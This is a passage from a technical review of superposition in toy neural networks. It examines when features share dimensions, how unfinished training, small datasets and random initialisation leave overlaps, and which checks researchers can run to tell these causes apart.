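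Sparsity raises a feature's kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, its second and fourth moments shrink in proportion to p, but the kurtosis divides the fourth moment by the square of the second, so it grows as 1/p. Scherlis and colleagues calculate that active values spread evenly between −a and a give a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. The threshold depends on the distribution. Active values of exactly 1 or −1 give a kurtosis of 1/p, so p must be below 1/3, while normally distributed values give 3/p, which is above 3 at any p below 1.

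A kurtosis k above 3 lets features share dimensions, but not all of them will. A feature shares if its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ depends on the number of dimensions and the importance of all the features. Features above this range each get their own dimension, and features below it are not represented. If a feature's nonzero values are evenly spread, the top of the range is only 1.3 times the bottom when the feature is nonzero with probability p = 0.5, but 8.5 times the bottom when p = 0.1.

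For example, suppose there are six features in three dimensions, with p = 0.1, and five of the features have an importance of 1. Scherlis and colleagues' formulas imply that the sixth shares dimensions if its importance is between about 0.18 and 2.1. If its importance is above 2.5, it gets a dedicated dimension however sparse the features are.

The toy autoencoder has no such limit in the same case. When Scherlis and colleagues trained it with six features and three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This is probably because six features fit into three antipodal pairs. Giving one feature its own dimension would leave five features for the other two dimensions, and dropping one of those five would add a loss proportional to p, while an antipodal pair's errors are proportional to p². With six features in five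 dimensions, the most important feature no longer shared a dimension, and the other five fit into the remaining four as one pair and three dedicated features.

The thresholds of 1/2, 4/7 and 0.6 apply only to particular networks and distributions, so none of them is a general test for superposition. In all the models, when dimensions are scarce, sharing them becomes more worthwhile as features become sparser or more similar in importance.

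### Partial and full representation

These examples have a handful of features. In a model with thousands, many are active at once even if each is rare, and their interference accumulates. In the earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues, which had 10,000 features and an average of 50 active per input, narrow layers dropped many features while the rest shared dimensions. As the width increased, fewer features were dropped, and eventually none were.

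Guo and colleagues call the two situations partial and full representation. They explain the change by comparing two costs. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, regardless of width. A represented feature suffers interference from all the other active features, and this declines as the layer gets wider, because directions in a wider space can overlap less. If E is the average number of active features, equal to np here, full representation becomes worthwhile at a width of order

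m* ~ E log(n/E)

For the experiment's distribution of feature values, the approximation makes the constant in front equal to 1. With n = 10,000 and E = 50, the predicted width is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. The trained models reported to represent all features fully have widths of 350 and above. The formula applies when E is large and n is much larger than E, so it is only a rough guide for a network with a few dozen features.

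At only half the predicted width, representing an average feature adds as much loss as dropping it. The predicted width is larger because each additional feature also increases the interference for all the others, and the best arrangement has to account for this as well as the feature's own loss.

The number of active features affects this width far more than the total number does. Doubling E to 100 raises the predicted width from 265 to about 460, while multiplying n by ten, with E still at 50, raises it only to about 380. Whether a layer is narrow for its task therefore depends on E as well as n. In this experiment, a layer of width 350 represents all 10,000 features but has only about one dimension for every 29 of them.

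Full representation is thus very different from dedicated dimensions. Guo and colleagues also show that, when independent features are rare, a layer with even one dimension too few does better with some overlap. If m features have dedicated dimensions, adding one more as the antipodal partner of an existing feature saves an amount of order p and costs an amount of order p². For equally important, rare and independent features, the predictions are:

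| Width | Arrangement with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Below about E log(n/E) | The network drops some features, and others share dimensions |
| Between about E log(n/E) and n | The network represents all features, and at least some share dimensions |
| n or more | Every feature has a dedicated dimension |

Evidence is mixed on which features a network drops when some are active more often than others. Guo and colleagues found that networks represent the more frequent features first and give them more of the available space. But in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) reported that networks with five equally important features and two dimensions tended to drop the most frequently active ones.

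The results may differ because Guo and colleagues' features were rare on average, with 10 active out of 10,000. If an on-off feature is active with probability p, dropping it and outputting its average adds p(1 − p) to the loss. This increases with p when features are rare but falls towards zero as p approaches 1. Similarly, Jake Ward suggested in a reply to Jain that the bias might stand in for features that are almost always active. Jain was not sure, because the effect did not appear when importance varied too. The experiment was small, with eight random seeds per setting, so it is weak evidence about networks in general.

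### When there are enough dimensions for every feature

If m is at least n, the budget is large enough to give every feature a capacity of 1. In Scherlis and colleagues' network, more capacity always lowers the loss, so each feature should receive that full capacity, whatever its importance or kurtosis. The formula for the loss confirms this, since both sums are zero when all the directions are orthogonal and each has squared length vᵢ.

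The earlier proof for independent features showed that the autoencoder has the same solution with directions of length 1. Shi and colleagues note that linear readings also have no error in this case. In Guo and colleagues' approximation, the loss of a fully represented layer contains the factor (n − m)/(n − 1), which reaches zero at m = n. Guo and colleagues trained only layers with m below n, but Prieto and colleagues and Bal both trained autoencoders with as many dimensions as features. In Bal's runs, every feature had its own dimension once training was long enough.

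Sparsity and importance no longer change which arrangement is best, but they still affect how much loss an overlap adds. Suppose two on-off features of importance 1 have unit directions with a dot product of c, and the biases are zero. If c is positive, each active feature adds an error of c to the other feature's output, and the average loss is 2pc². If c is negative, the ReLU removes the interference unless both features are active, so the average loss is 2p²c². With p = 0.01, the loss is 0.005 for a dot product of 0.5 and 0.00005 for a dot product of −0.5, a hundred times less. If both features have an importance of 0.1, both losses are ten times smaller.

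Overlaps between sparse features add little to the loss, particularly if they are negative, so a low loss is poor evidence that the features have separated. The loss is still lower when the features are orthogonal, so the small penalty can explain why an overlap remains but not why it would be optimal.

To apply this prediction to a real layer, a researcher must count all the features that would help reduce the loss, including unlabelled ones. A layer with 20 dimensions and 12 known features may have another 30 unknown ones, in which case the usual explanation, a shortage of dimensions, applies. The rank of the activations can help show whether there is a shortage. If the activations vary along only eight of the 20 dimensions while 12 independent features overlap, the network isn't using dimensions that would have lowered its loss, and neither sparsity nor importance can explain that.

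## Ruling out unfinished training and small training sets

Overlaps between sparse features add little to the loss, so gradient descent can take a very long time to separate them, even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. A small training set can also leave overlaps in place, because it may not contain the inputs on which they cause errors.

### Arrangements that tie

The ReLU removes negative interference on inputs with a single active feature. Every arrangement of feature directions without acute angles therefore has the same loss, zero, when all inputs are of this kind, the directions have length 1, and the biases are zero.

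These arrangements include orthogonal axes, antipodal pairs, and larger simplices, in which k + 1 directions spread out evenly in k dimensions, such as a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three. The table shows five ways to arrange 12 features in a layer with 20 dimensions, all with zero loss on single-feature inputs. The last column gives the approximate loss if the features are instead independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

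| Arrangement | Dot product within a group | Dᵢ | Dimensions in use | Loss at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six antipodal pairs | −1 | 1/2 | 6 | 0.0012 |
| Four triangles | −1/2 | 2/3 | 8 | 0.0006 |
| Three tetrahedra | −1/3 | 3/4 | 9 | 0.0004 |
| One simplex of 12 directions | −1/11 | 11/12 | 11 | 0.0001 |
| Twelve orthogonal directions | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

A model that always outputs zeros has a loss of 0.12. Six antipodal pairs, the worst arrangement in the table, remove 99% of that loss while using only six of the 20 dimensions, even though some inputs become unreadable. Shi and colleagues point out that the three directions in a triangle cancel out when all three features are equally active, so no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. But at p = 0.01, all three features of a given triangle are active in only one input in a million.

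### The pull towards a right angle

Inputs with several active features break the tie, but only weakly. For two independent on-off features with unit directions and zero biases, the earlier calculation gave a loss of 2pc² if their dot product is c (an acute angle) and only 2p²c² if it is −c (an obtuse angle). The difference comes from inputs with exactly one active feature, as the squared errors, added over both outputs, show:

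| Active features | Probability | Error, acute angle | Error, obtuse angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 2p(1 − p) | c² | 0 |
| Both | p² | 2c² | 2c² |

The pull towards a right angle depends on how fast the loss falls as c shrinks. That rate is 4pc for an acute angle and 4p²c for an obtuse one, so the obtuse pull is 100 times weaker at p = 0.01. Feature values spread between 0 and 1 would change the constants but not the powers of p. Both pulls weaken as the directions approach a right angle.

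These derivatives also give a rough training time. If the directions keep a length of 1, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes an acute overlap c by about −8ηpc(1 − c²). For an obtuse overlap, p² replaces p. With a learning rate of 0.01 and p = 0.01, shrinking an acute overlap from 0.5 to 0.05 takes about 3,100 steps, and shrinking an obtuse overlap from −0.5 to −0.05 takes about 306,000.

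Antipodal pairs are even slower. At exactly 180 degrees the pull is zero, because turning a direction slightly one way lowers the loss by as much as turning it the other way. A pair that starts one degree away from 180 needs about 880,000 steps to reach an overlap of 0.05. The Adam optimiser, which rescales updates, may shorten these times considerably, so the figures are only a rough guide to how training time grows with sparsity and can't predict how long a particular run will take.

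They also assume that each step uses the average over all possible inputs, but in practice it uses a batch. In a batch of 1,024 inputs, a feature with p = 0.01 is active about ten times, but only about one batch in ten contains an input where two such features are active together. Only those inputs penalise an obtuse overlap between the two features. At p = 0.001, only about one batch in 1,000 contains one.

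### Overlap that longer training removed

Bal ran into this problem in the toy model while preparing tests of sparse autoencoders. The experiment had 20 equally important features in 20 dimensions, with seven levels of sparsity and three random seeds for each level. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features overlapped when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% overlapped when each was absent from 99%. Since the layer had room for every feature, Bal suspected an error and trained the affected models again for 8,000 steps. No features then counted as overlapping, and the loss was close to zero.

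Bal's explanation is that a very sparse feature appears in few training batches, so it rarely receives the gradients that would move its direction. The calculation above adds a second reason, that obtuse overlaps produce gradients only when both features appear together. Between 95% and 99% sparsity, the pull on an acute overlap becomes five times weaker and the pull on an obtuse one 25 times weaker, which fits the sharp rise from 8% to 82%.

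The result depends somewhat on how Bal classified features. A feature counted as dedicated if its dimensionality was above 0.9. Two unit directions can pass that threshold with a dot product of up to 0.33, so some overlaps may have remained after 8,000 steps. The percentages at 1,500 steps are also uncertain if Bal's code used the incorrect formula printed in the paper, which scores directions shorter than 1 too high. The error would matter less at 8,000 steps, because a loss near zero requires lengths close to 1, where the correct and incorrect formulas agree.

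The rest of the grid consists of the more crowded layers mentioned earlier:

| Features absent from | Dedicated, 40 features | Dedicated, 80 features | Dedicated, 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The entries of 100% can't be literally true, because 20 dimensions can't give 40 or more features a dimension each. Dropped features may have been left out, or the incorrect formula may have scored them as dedicated. The grid also conflicts with the trend Bal reports for these layers. At 30% sparsity, sharing was common with 40 features but absent with 80 or 160. These problems don't affect the main finding for 20 features, that more training removed the overlap.

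### A control with classifiers

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the width of a different small network. Its input contains evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input to m dimensions and then computes a score for each class.

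With fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions overlapped, and adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to cause a wrong answer, exploited the overlaps. With as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This network is linear and learns from a different loss, so obtuse overlaps, which add almost no loss in the toy model, do add loss here. The control therefore supports the claim that enough dimensions remove overlap, but it provides little evidence about how long very sparse features take to separate.

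Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer before the output. When they made this layer wider, the overlap shrank but did not disappear. With ten classes, the average absolute cosine between class directions fell from 0.61 at width 2 to 0.12 at width 10. With 100 classes, it fell from 0.16 at width 20 to 0.06 at width 100.

The remaining overlap does not necessarily mean that training was unfinished. A classifier's answer depends only on the differences between class scores, so ten classes need only nine dimensions. If ten directions form a regular simplex, the cosine between any two is −1/9, or about 0.11 in absolute value. The classes are also not independent. Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns of overlap across random seeds, with related classes such as cats and dogs closer together.

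In Bal's models and these classifiers, the layer has exactly as many dimensions as there are features or classes. Extra dimensions should not make separation harder, since random directions start closer to right angles in a wider space, but neither experiment tested a layer with spare dimensions.

### Plateaus in the loss

The common practice of stopping training when the loss levels off can end training too early in toy models, because their loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Elhage and colleagues observed such drops in models with many equally important features. As the loss fell, some features jumped from one dimensionality to another, and some swapped places.

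*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies these plateaus with six features, two dimensions and one active feature per input. It proves that several arrangements with features at the corners of a regular polygon are critical points of the loss. The gradient is zero at a critical point, so training slows down near it even if a better arrangement exists.

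In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training moved from one plateau in the loss to the next. Some runs started near a square, which represents four features, and moved to a pentagon, which represents five. The model then learned to output a constant for the missing sixth feature, which lowered the loss from 0.069 to 0.062. A hexagon represents all six features and has a loss of 0.048. They never saw a run move from a pentagon to a hexagon, though they say it may happen with low probability.

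Neubauer and Assis replicated this work and extended it to ten levels of sparsity, with 4,000 runs of 20,000 epochs each. The final losses again clustered at separate levels. Hexagons were the best solutions for the sparsest data, but runs that started near a random square seldom reached one, and some stayed in a square until training ended. A few extra runs suggested that a learning rate ten times higher would have produced more hexagons.

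Many of the worse solutions had "dead" features, each with a very short direction and a large negative bias. The ReLU outputs zero for a dead feature on every input, so there is almost no gradient to restore it, and longer training may never help. A dead feature also differs from an overlapping one, which is another reason to check the lengths of the directions before interpreting their angles.

All these models had too few dimensions, so their polygons are not what to expect in a wide layer, but a wide layer can also have plateaus. An exact antipodal pair is a critical point even if the layer has unused dimensions, because the gradient has no component that points into them. Random initial weights will rarely produce an exact pair, but training can slow down near one. A flat loss curve alone therefore does not show that an overlap is permanent.

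### Superposition and learning speed

Superposition can also make a network look better partway through training than one that gives every feature its own dimension. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases with 1,024 features, some much more common than others. A "student" network learned to copy a fixed "teacher" network, which multiplies each feature by a constant.

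Without superposition, the student learned features one after another, starting with the most common. The error on each feature's weight shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to how often the feature appears, so a feature ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Partway through one run, the student had learned about 400 features and had barely begun to learn the rest.

With superposition, the student received the features through a narrower layer with random, overlapping directions. This mixed common and rare features together, and the student learned all of them at a similar pace. In the middle of training, its loss fell roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, so doubling the training time roughly halved the loss. Without superposition, the loss in one setting fell as t^−0.09, a rate at which halving it takes about 2,000 times as much training.

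The narrow student's advantage was temporary, because its loss eventually levelled off above zero, while the wide student's loss can continue towards zero. A lower loss halfway through training is therefore poor evidence that overlap is the better final arrangement. The experiment also does not show that a network with spare dimensions would develop overlapping features because they speed up learning, since Chen and colleagues fixed the overlapping directions in advance.

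### When the network stores training examples

More training steps may not help if the training set is too small. In a fixed set of 1,024 inputs with p = 0.01, about 90% of feature pairs never occur together. An antipodal pair of two such features has zero training loss, so repeating the same inputs will never separate them.

A small training set can also change what the network represents. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a toy model with 10,000 features, each active in one input in 1,000, and usually two dimensions. The experiments varied the number of training examples, T, and scaled every example to the same length.

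With few examples, the feature directions looked scattered without order, but the examples' activations formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The model had memorised individual examples instead of learning features that would help with new inputs. With many examples, it represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these extremes, the arrangements were harder to interpret, and the loss on new inputs rose and then fell again as the number of examples grew.

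To track how the model changed as the training set grew, Henighan and colleagues computed a dimensionality for each training example, using the example's activations in place of a feature direction. In the polygons that formed with small training sets, each example's dimensionality was 2/T, as expected when T examples share two dimensions equally. The feature dimensionalities were small for these training sets, and a few became large only after the training set had grown.

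Two outside researchers replicated the main results in comments published with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn found similar patterns with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, although the model began to learn features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Jermyn also varied how often features were active and found that models learned a feature once it had appeared about ten times in the training set. Changing the weight decay did not move this threshold. The pattern was less clean in models with more dimensions, so ten appearances is only a rough guide.

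Counting only features can overstate a layer's spare dimensions if the network has memorised training examples. Suppose a layer has 20 dimensions and the data contain 12 features, but the network has also memorised 500 examples. The layer seems to have eight spare dimensions, but it stores far more items than it has dimensions. Repeated examples can displace features even in a large training set. When one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, Jermyn's model stored it in place of one of the five features in the pentagon.

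Henighan and colleagues demonstrated all this with scarce dimensions. A simple case shows that a layer with spare dimensions can store examples too. Suppose features 1 and 2 occur in the training set only together, both with strength 1. If they share one direction of length 1/√2, each output is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is correct. Two orthogonal directions of length 1 give the same training loss. The two solutions differ on a new input that contains only feature 1, for which the shared direction gives an output of 1/2 for both features.

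The amount of data can also have a subtler effect, changing which arrangement the same model favours on the same task. In the model with six features and two dimensions, Chen and colleagues also sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, which combines a starting distribution over weights with how well they fit the data. The samples switched from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 training examples, though ordinary training need not follow the posterior.

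### Running the check

The test for unfinished training is to save the feature directions at regular intervals, continue training, and plot the dot products over time. Pairs at acute angles and pairs at obtuse angles need separate plots because their overlaps shrink at different speeds. Many training schedules reduce the learning rate to almost zero by the end, so it may need to be raised before training continues. Otherwise the directions will stay still even if the loss would separate them.

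The number of extra steps should depend on the rarest features of interest. Under plain gradient descent, the time needed grows as 1/p for acute overlaps and 1/p² for obtuse ones. The table compares these times with those at p = 0.1, and gives the number of independent training examples needed for a feature, or a pair of features, to appear ten times on average:

| p | Relative steps, acute | Relative steps, obtuse | Examples per feature | Examples per pair |
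|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |

If training for the full budget is impractical, a researcher can instead continue training a toy model on denser inputs. This works when the features are independent and the model is wide enough, because orthogonal directions are then optimal at every p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the pull on an obtuse overlap 100 times stronger. If the overlap then disappears, the loss can separate the features when training starts from that overlap, and slow training becomes a plausible explanation for the original result. In a network trained on real data, choosing inputs that contain both features has a similar effect, but it also changes the correlations between features and may move the optimum.

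To test whether a small training set is responsible, researchers can train the same model on sets of different sizes, keeping the number of steps fixed so that only the data change. Toy experiments can remove the limit by generating new inputs for every batch. A much lower loss on training inputs than on new ones, along with high dimensionalities for training examples and low ones for features, suggests memorisation.

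If the overlap between features keeps shrinking as training continues, training was unfinished, even if the loss had already levelled off. If the overlap shrinks only with more data, the training set was too small. If neither longer training nor more data reduces it, the cause may be correlated features, weight decay, or a collision between features at initialisation.

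## Checking for collisions left by random initialisation

Overlap that survives longer training and more data may date from the start of training. Random initial weights sometimes give two unrelated features the same strongest neuron, and training can then make the sharing permanent. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity, because it depends on chance and isn't needed for a low loss. They described it in a forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and then in the workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. In their experiments, 256 features shared neurons in layers of up to 4,096 neurons. These experiments are the main demonstration that features can share dimensions in a layer with many to spare.

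### A toy model with a sparsity penalty

The model is the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues without its biases. Unlike in the original, each training input contains exactly one active feature, with strength 1, so no two features occur together. The loss also adds an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, proportional to the sum of their absolute values.

When only feature i is active, the hidden activations are simply wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ). The loss over all n inputs is therefore

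L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights of feature i on all m neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent changes each feature direction at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

This version omits a factor of 4 from the first two terms, which only rescales λ and the training time t. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the three terms as forces:

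- Feature benefit lengthens the direction until its length is 1.
- Interference pushes the direction away from any other direction at an acute angle to it.
- Regularisation pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength, whatever the weight's size.

The L1 penalty favours directions that lie along neuron axes. A direction of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along a single neuron axis, but √m if it is spread evenly over all m neurons. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so its penalty is the same for both directions.

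### Why one neuron wins each feature

The initial weights are independent normal values with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so each feature starts out spread over all the neurons. Without interference, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at the rate

d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)(|wᵢₖ| − θ)

where θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²).

Weights larger than the threshold θ grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. For example, if λ is 0.01 and ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.8, then θ is 0.05, so a weight of 0.06 grows and a weight of 0.04 shrinks. The gap between two non-zero weights of the same feature widens at a rate proportional to the gap, so without interference, the weight that starts largest stays largest.

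The threshold rises during training. The length of wᵢ soon settles near the point where feature benefit and regularisation balance, which gives 1 − ‖wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖wᵢ‖₁/‖wᵢ‖². Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

θ ≈ ‖wᵢ‖²/‖wᵢ‖₁ = Σₖ wᵢₖ² / Σₖ |wᵢₖ|

The threshold is an average of the feature's weight sizes in which larger weights count for more. Unless all the non-zero weights are equal, some of them lie below it. With weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the threshold is about 0.58, so the 0.7 weight grows while the other two shrink. Each weight that disappears raises the average, and this continues until only one weight is left. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic.

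The time a feature takes to settle on one neuron depends on the penalty strength, λ. According to *Incidental polysemanticity*, the number of neurons that a feature uses stays near m, the total number of neurons, until training time t reaches about 1/(λ√m). It then falls as 1/(λt)² and reaches one when t is about 1/λ. With 100,000 neurons and λ = 10⁻⁵, the values in one of the post's simulations, a feature's weights start to disappear after roughly 300 units of training time, and only one is left after roughly 100,000.

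So a weaker penalty slows the process without changing the outcome. But if the penalty is too strong, with λ much larger than 1/√m, nearly all the initial weights are below the threshold, and the features disappear before any neuron can come to represent them.

### Collisions that last and collisions that don't

At first, interference has little effect on which neuron wins. The dot products between random directions are only about 1/√m in size, the ReLU removes the half that are negative, and the positive ones shrink exponentially. Interference becomes important later, when most weights are gone and two features may share exactly one neuron k. Their dot product is then wᵢₖwⱼₖ, and what happens next depends on the signs of the two weights.

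If the two weights have the same sign, their product is positive and each feature causes errors in the other's output. Interference shrinks wᵢₖ at the rate wᵢₖwⱼₖ² and wⱼₖ at the rate wⱼₖwᵢₖ². For weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the rates are 0.15 and 0.18, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. One or both weights quickly drop to zero, and a feature that loses its weight must be represented by another neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a malign collision.

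If the two weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU removes it, so nothing pushes the features apart. In this "benign" collision, one weight grows to nearly 1 and the other to nearly −1, forming an antipodal pair along a single neuron. Since no training input contains both features, the pair has the same loss as two features with a neuron each, making it one of the tied arrangements described earlier. More training on the same kind of data will never separate the two features.

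Such a pair counts as superposition because the ReLU decoder can still recover both features on these inputs. The layer may have hundreds of unused neurons at the same time.

### How many pairs to expect

By symmetry, each of the m neurons is equally likely to have a feature's largest initial weight. Two features therefore have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. Their weights on it have opposite signs half the time, which makes the probability of a benign collision 1/(2m). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is

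n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

The table shows what this implies for a layer with 256 features and for one with 12.

| Neurons per feature | Expected pairs, 12 features | Expected pairs, 256 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 1 |

With 256 features, the expected number of collisions falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons. If a shortage of dimensions were the only cause of collisions, 256 neurons would be enough to avoid them. With 10,000 features, the layer would need more than 25 million neurons, so *Incidental polysemanticity* describes widening the layer as an unrealistic solution.

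Small layers can have pairs too. In the running example of 12 features and 20 dimensions, the formula predicts about 1.7 pairs per training run. If the number varies like a count of rare independent events, roughly one run in five will have none.

Lecomte and colleagues tested the prediction by training the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of neurons, and the predicted constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. When asked whether the features lined up with neurons, they reported that every weight in these networks had ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1.

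The formula matches better than its derivation guarantees. It counts pairs of features as if no neuron attracted more than two, and it ignores where features go when malign collisions displace them. With 256 neurons, only about 40 should start out as the strongest neuron for at least one feature with a positive weight and at least one with a negative weight. Displaced features that settle on occupied neurons would have to supply most of the other 24 pairs. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm theory of how the three forces act together, or of how often the largest initial weight ends up dominant.

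### Noise in the neurons

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* identifies neural noise as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. Noise can replace the L1 penalty only if it makes directions along the neuron axes better than others, and not every kind of noise does.

Suppose each neuron's activation receives independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². If the noise is Gaussian, readings along all directions of length 1 have the same noise distribution, so the neuron axes have no advantage. If each neuron's noise is instead +σ or −σ with equal probability, the noise in a reading depends on its direction. A reading along a neuron axis always has noise of size σ. A reading spread over many neurons adds up many small contributions, so its noise is nearly Gaussian and sometimes much larger than σ.

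The difference affects outputs that should be zero. If the dot product between the inactive feature and the active one is −σ, noise of size σ never makes the output positive. A reading along a neuron axis therefore has no error, while the spread-out reading has an average squared error of about 0.075σ², so the noise favours directions close to the neuron axes.

Heavy-tailed noise has the opposite effect. If a neuron's noise is zero nine times out of ten and large otherwise, with the same variance, the error along a neuron axis is about 0.23σ². Spreading the feature over many neurons reduces this towards 0.075σ².

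In this calculation, noise favours the neuron axes only if its kurtosis is below 3, the value for Gaussian noise. The preference also depends on the dot products being slightly negative. If the dot product is exactly zero, all symmetric noise with the same variance causes the same average error of σ²/2. But noise encourages negative dot products, because they leave a margin before an output that should be zero becomes positive.

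### Features that never occur together

A commenter on the forum post objected that the result probably depends heavily on no input having two active features. If each feature were active independently, as in the original toy model, antipodal pairs would sometimes cause errors. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, probably to zero if features were active often enough and training lasted long enough.

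The respondent agreed that the result is sensitive to this assumption, but argued that the assumption is fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate in most cases, and agreed that an experiment should test this.

A rough calculation suggests that either prediction could be correct, depending on the activation probability p and the penalty λ. To separate an existing pair, training has to give one of the features a weight on an unused neuron. A new weight of size ε reduces the error on inputs that contain both features, which lowers the loss by an amount of order p²ε². It also increases the L1 penalty whenever the feature is active, which raises the loss by about λpε. For small enough ε, the increase is always larger than the reduction, so even a weak penalty keeps the pair together under very small disturbances.

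The saving exceeds the cost once ε is of order λ/p. If p is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, this threshold is about 10, which is more than the full length of a feature direction, so the pair can't separate by growing such a weight. If λ is 10⁻⁵, the threshold is about 0.001, and the randomness of ordinary training might be enough to separate the pair. Incidental pairs should therefore persist most when the features are rare and the penalty is strong.

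No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying how often features occur together and counting the colliding pairs that remain. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites the original result and describes polysemanticity as a possible "stable attractor", but that result comes from data in which features never occur together.

Two studies examine co-occurrence in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features, rather than in the layer that stores them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) varied the co-occurrence of artificial features and found that its autoencoder learned them successfully only when co-occurrence was below a certain level. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that autoencoders merge features that are often active together, even if they are not positively correlated. The role of co-occurrence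 is also reversed: frequent co-occurrence encourages an autoencoder to merge features, whereas incidental pairs carry no penalty because their features do not occur together.

### What the penalty contributes

The same commenter asked why the model needed an L1 penalty. Without the penalty, benign collisions don't increase the loss, so one might expect removing it to produce even more polysemantic neurons.

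According to the reply, every neuron would then indeed have a non-zero weight for every feature. But without the penalty, nothing would single out the neuron axes, so only the angles between features would matter. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, the features are at least 90 degrees apart in every solution with the lowest loss.

Obtuse overlap therefore adds no loss because each input contains only a single feature, and the penalty determines how large the overlap becomes. Without the penalty, many pairs of features would keep a small negative dot product from initialisation, typically about 0.03 in size with 1,000 neurons. The penalty replaces these small overlaps with dot products that are either 0 or close to −1.

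These incidental pairs also require neurons that can take negative values, as in the toy model's hidden layer. If the hidden neurons had their own ReLU, a feature with a weight of −1 on a single neuron would produce an activation of 0, and the network would lose it. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to the hidden neurons of an ordinary ReLU network.

*Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that few networks use an L1 penalty on activations and that the neuron axes usually matter for other reasons. It proposes studying whether activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, cause a similar winner-take-all dynamic. It suggests that sharing a neuron could also be harmless if two features occur only in different contexts, because a network could use the context to work out which feature activated the neuron.

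### Running the check

To find out whether a shared neuron comes from initialisation, a researcher can retrain the network with a different random seed, width or penalty. If the explanation above is correct, the changes should have these effects:

| Change | Expected effect on incidental pairs |
|---|---|
| New random seed | Different features form pairs |
| Twice as many neurons | The average number of pairs halves |
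| Weaker L1 penalty, proportionally longer training | The number stays about the same |
| No L1 penalty, retrained from the start | Pairs along single neurons disappear |

The random seed is the easiest thing to change. In a network with 20 neurons, any particular pair of features should share a neuron by chance in only about one run in 40. If the same two features share a neuron in three runs out of five, chance is a poor explanation, and a correlation between the features is more likely.

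Testing the effect of width takes more runs because there are few colliding pairs to count. With 12 features, doubling the width from 20 to 40 should reduce the average number of colliding pairs from about 1.7 to about 0.8. Telling these averages apart reliably takes around 20 seeds at each width. The number of pairs should keep falling as the layer gets wider, whereas overlap caused only by a shortage of dimensions should disappear once there is a dimension for every feature.

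Tests of the penalty have to train the network for several times 1/λ, because before then features are still spread over several neurons and the winners are not yet clear. Removing the penalty from a trained network is also a poor test, because an exact antipodal pair may stay in place after its original cause is gone.

All these tests should measure the network's own feature directions, not the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. If an autoencoder learns 16 non-zero directions for a layer with 12 dimensions, some of them must overlap, even if the network stores eight features in eight separate dimensions.

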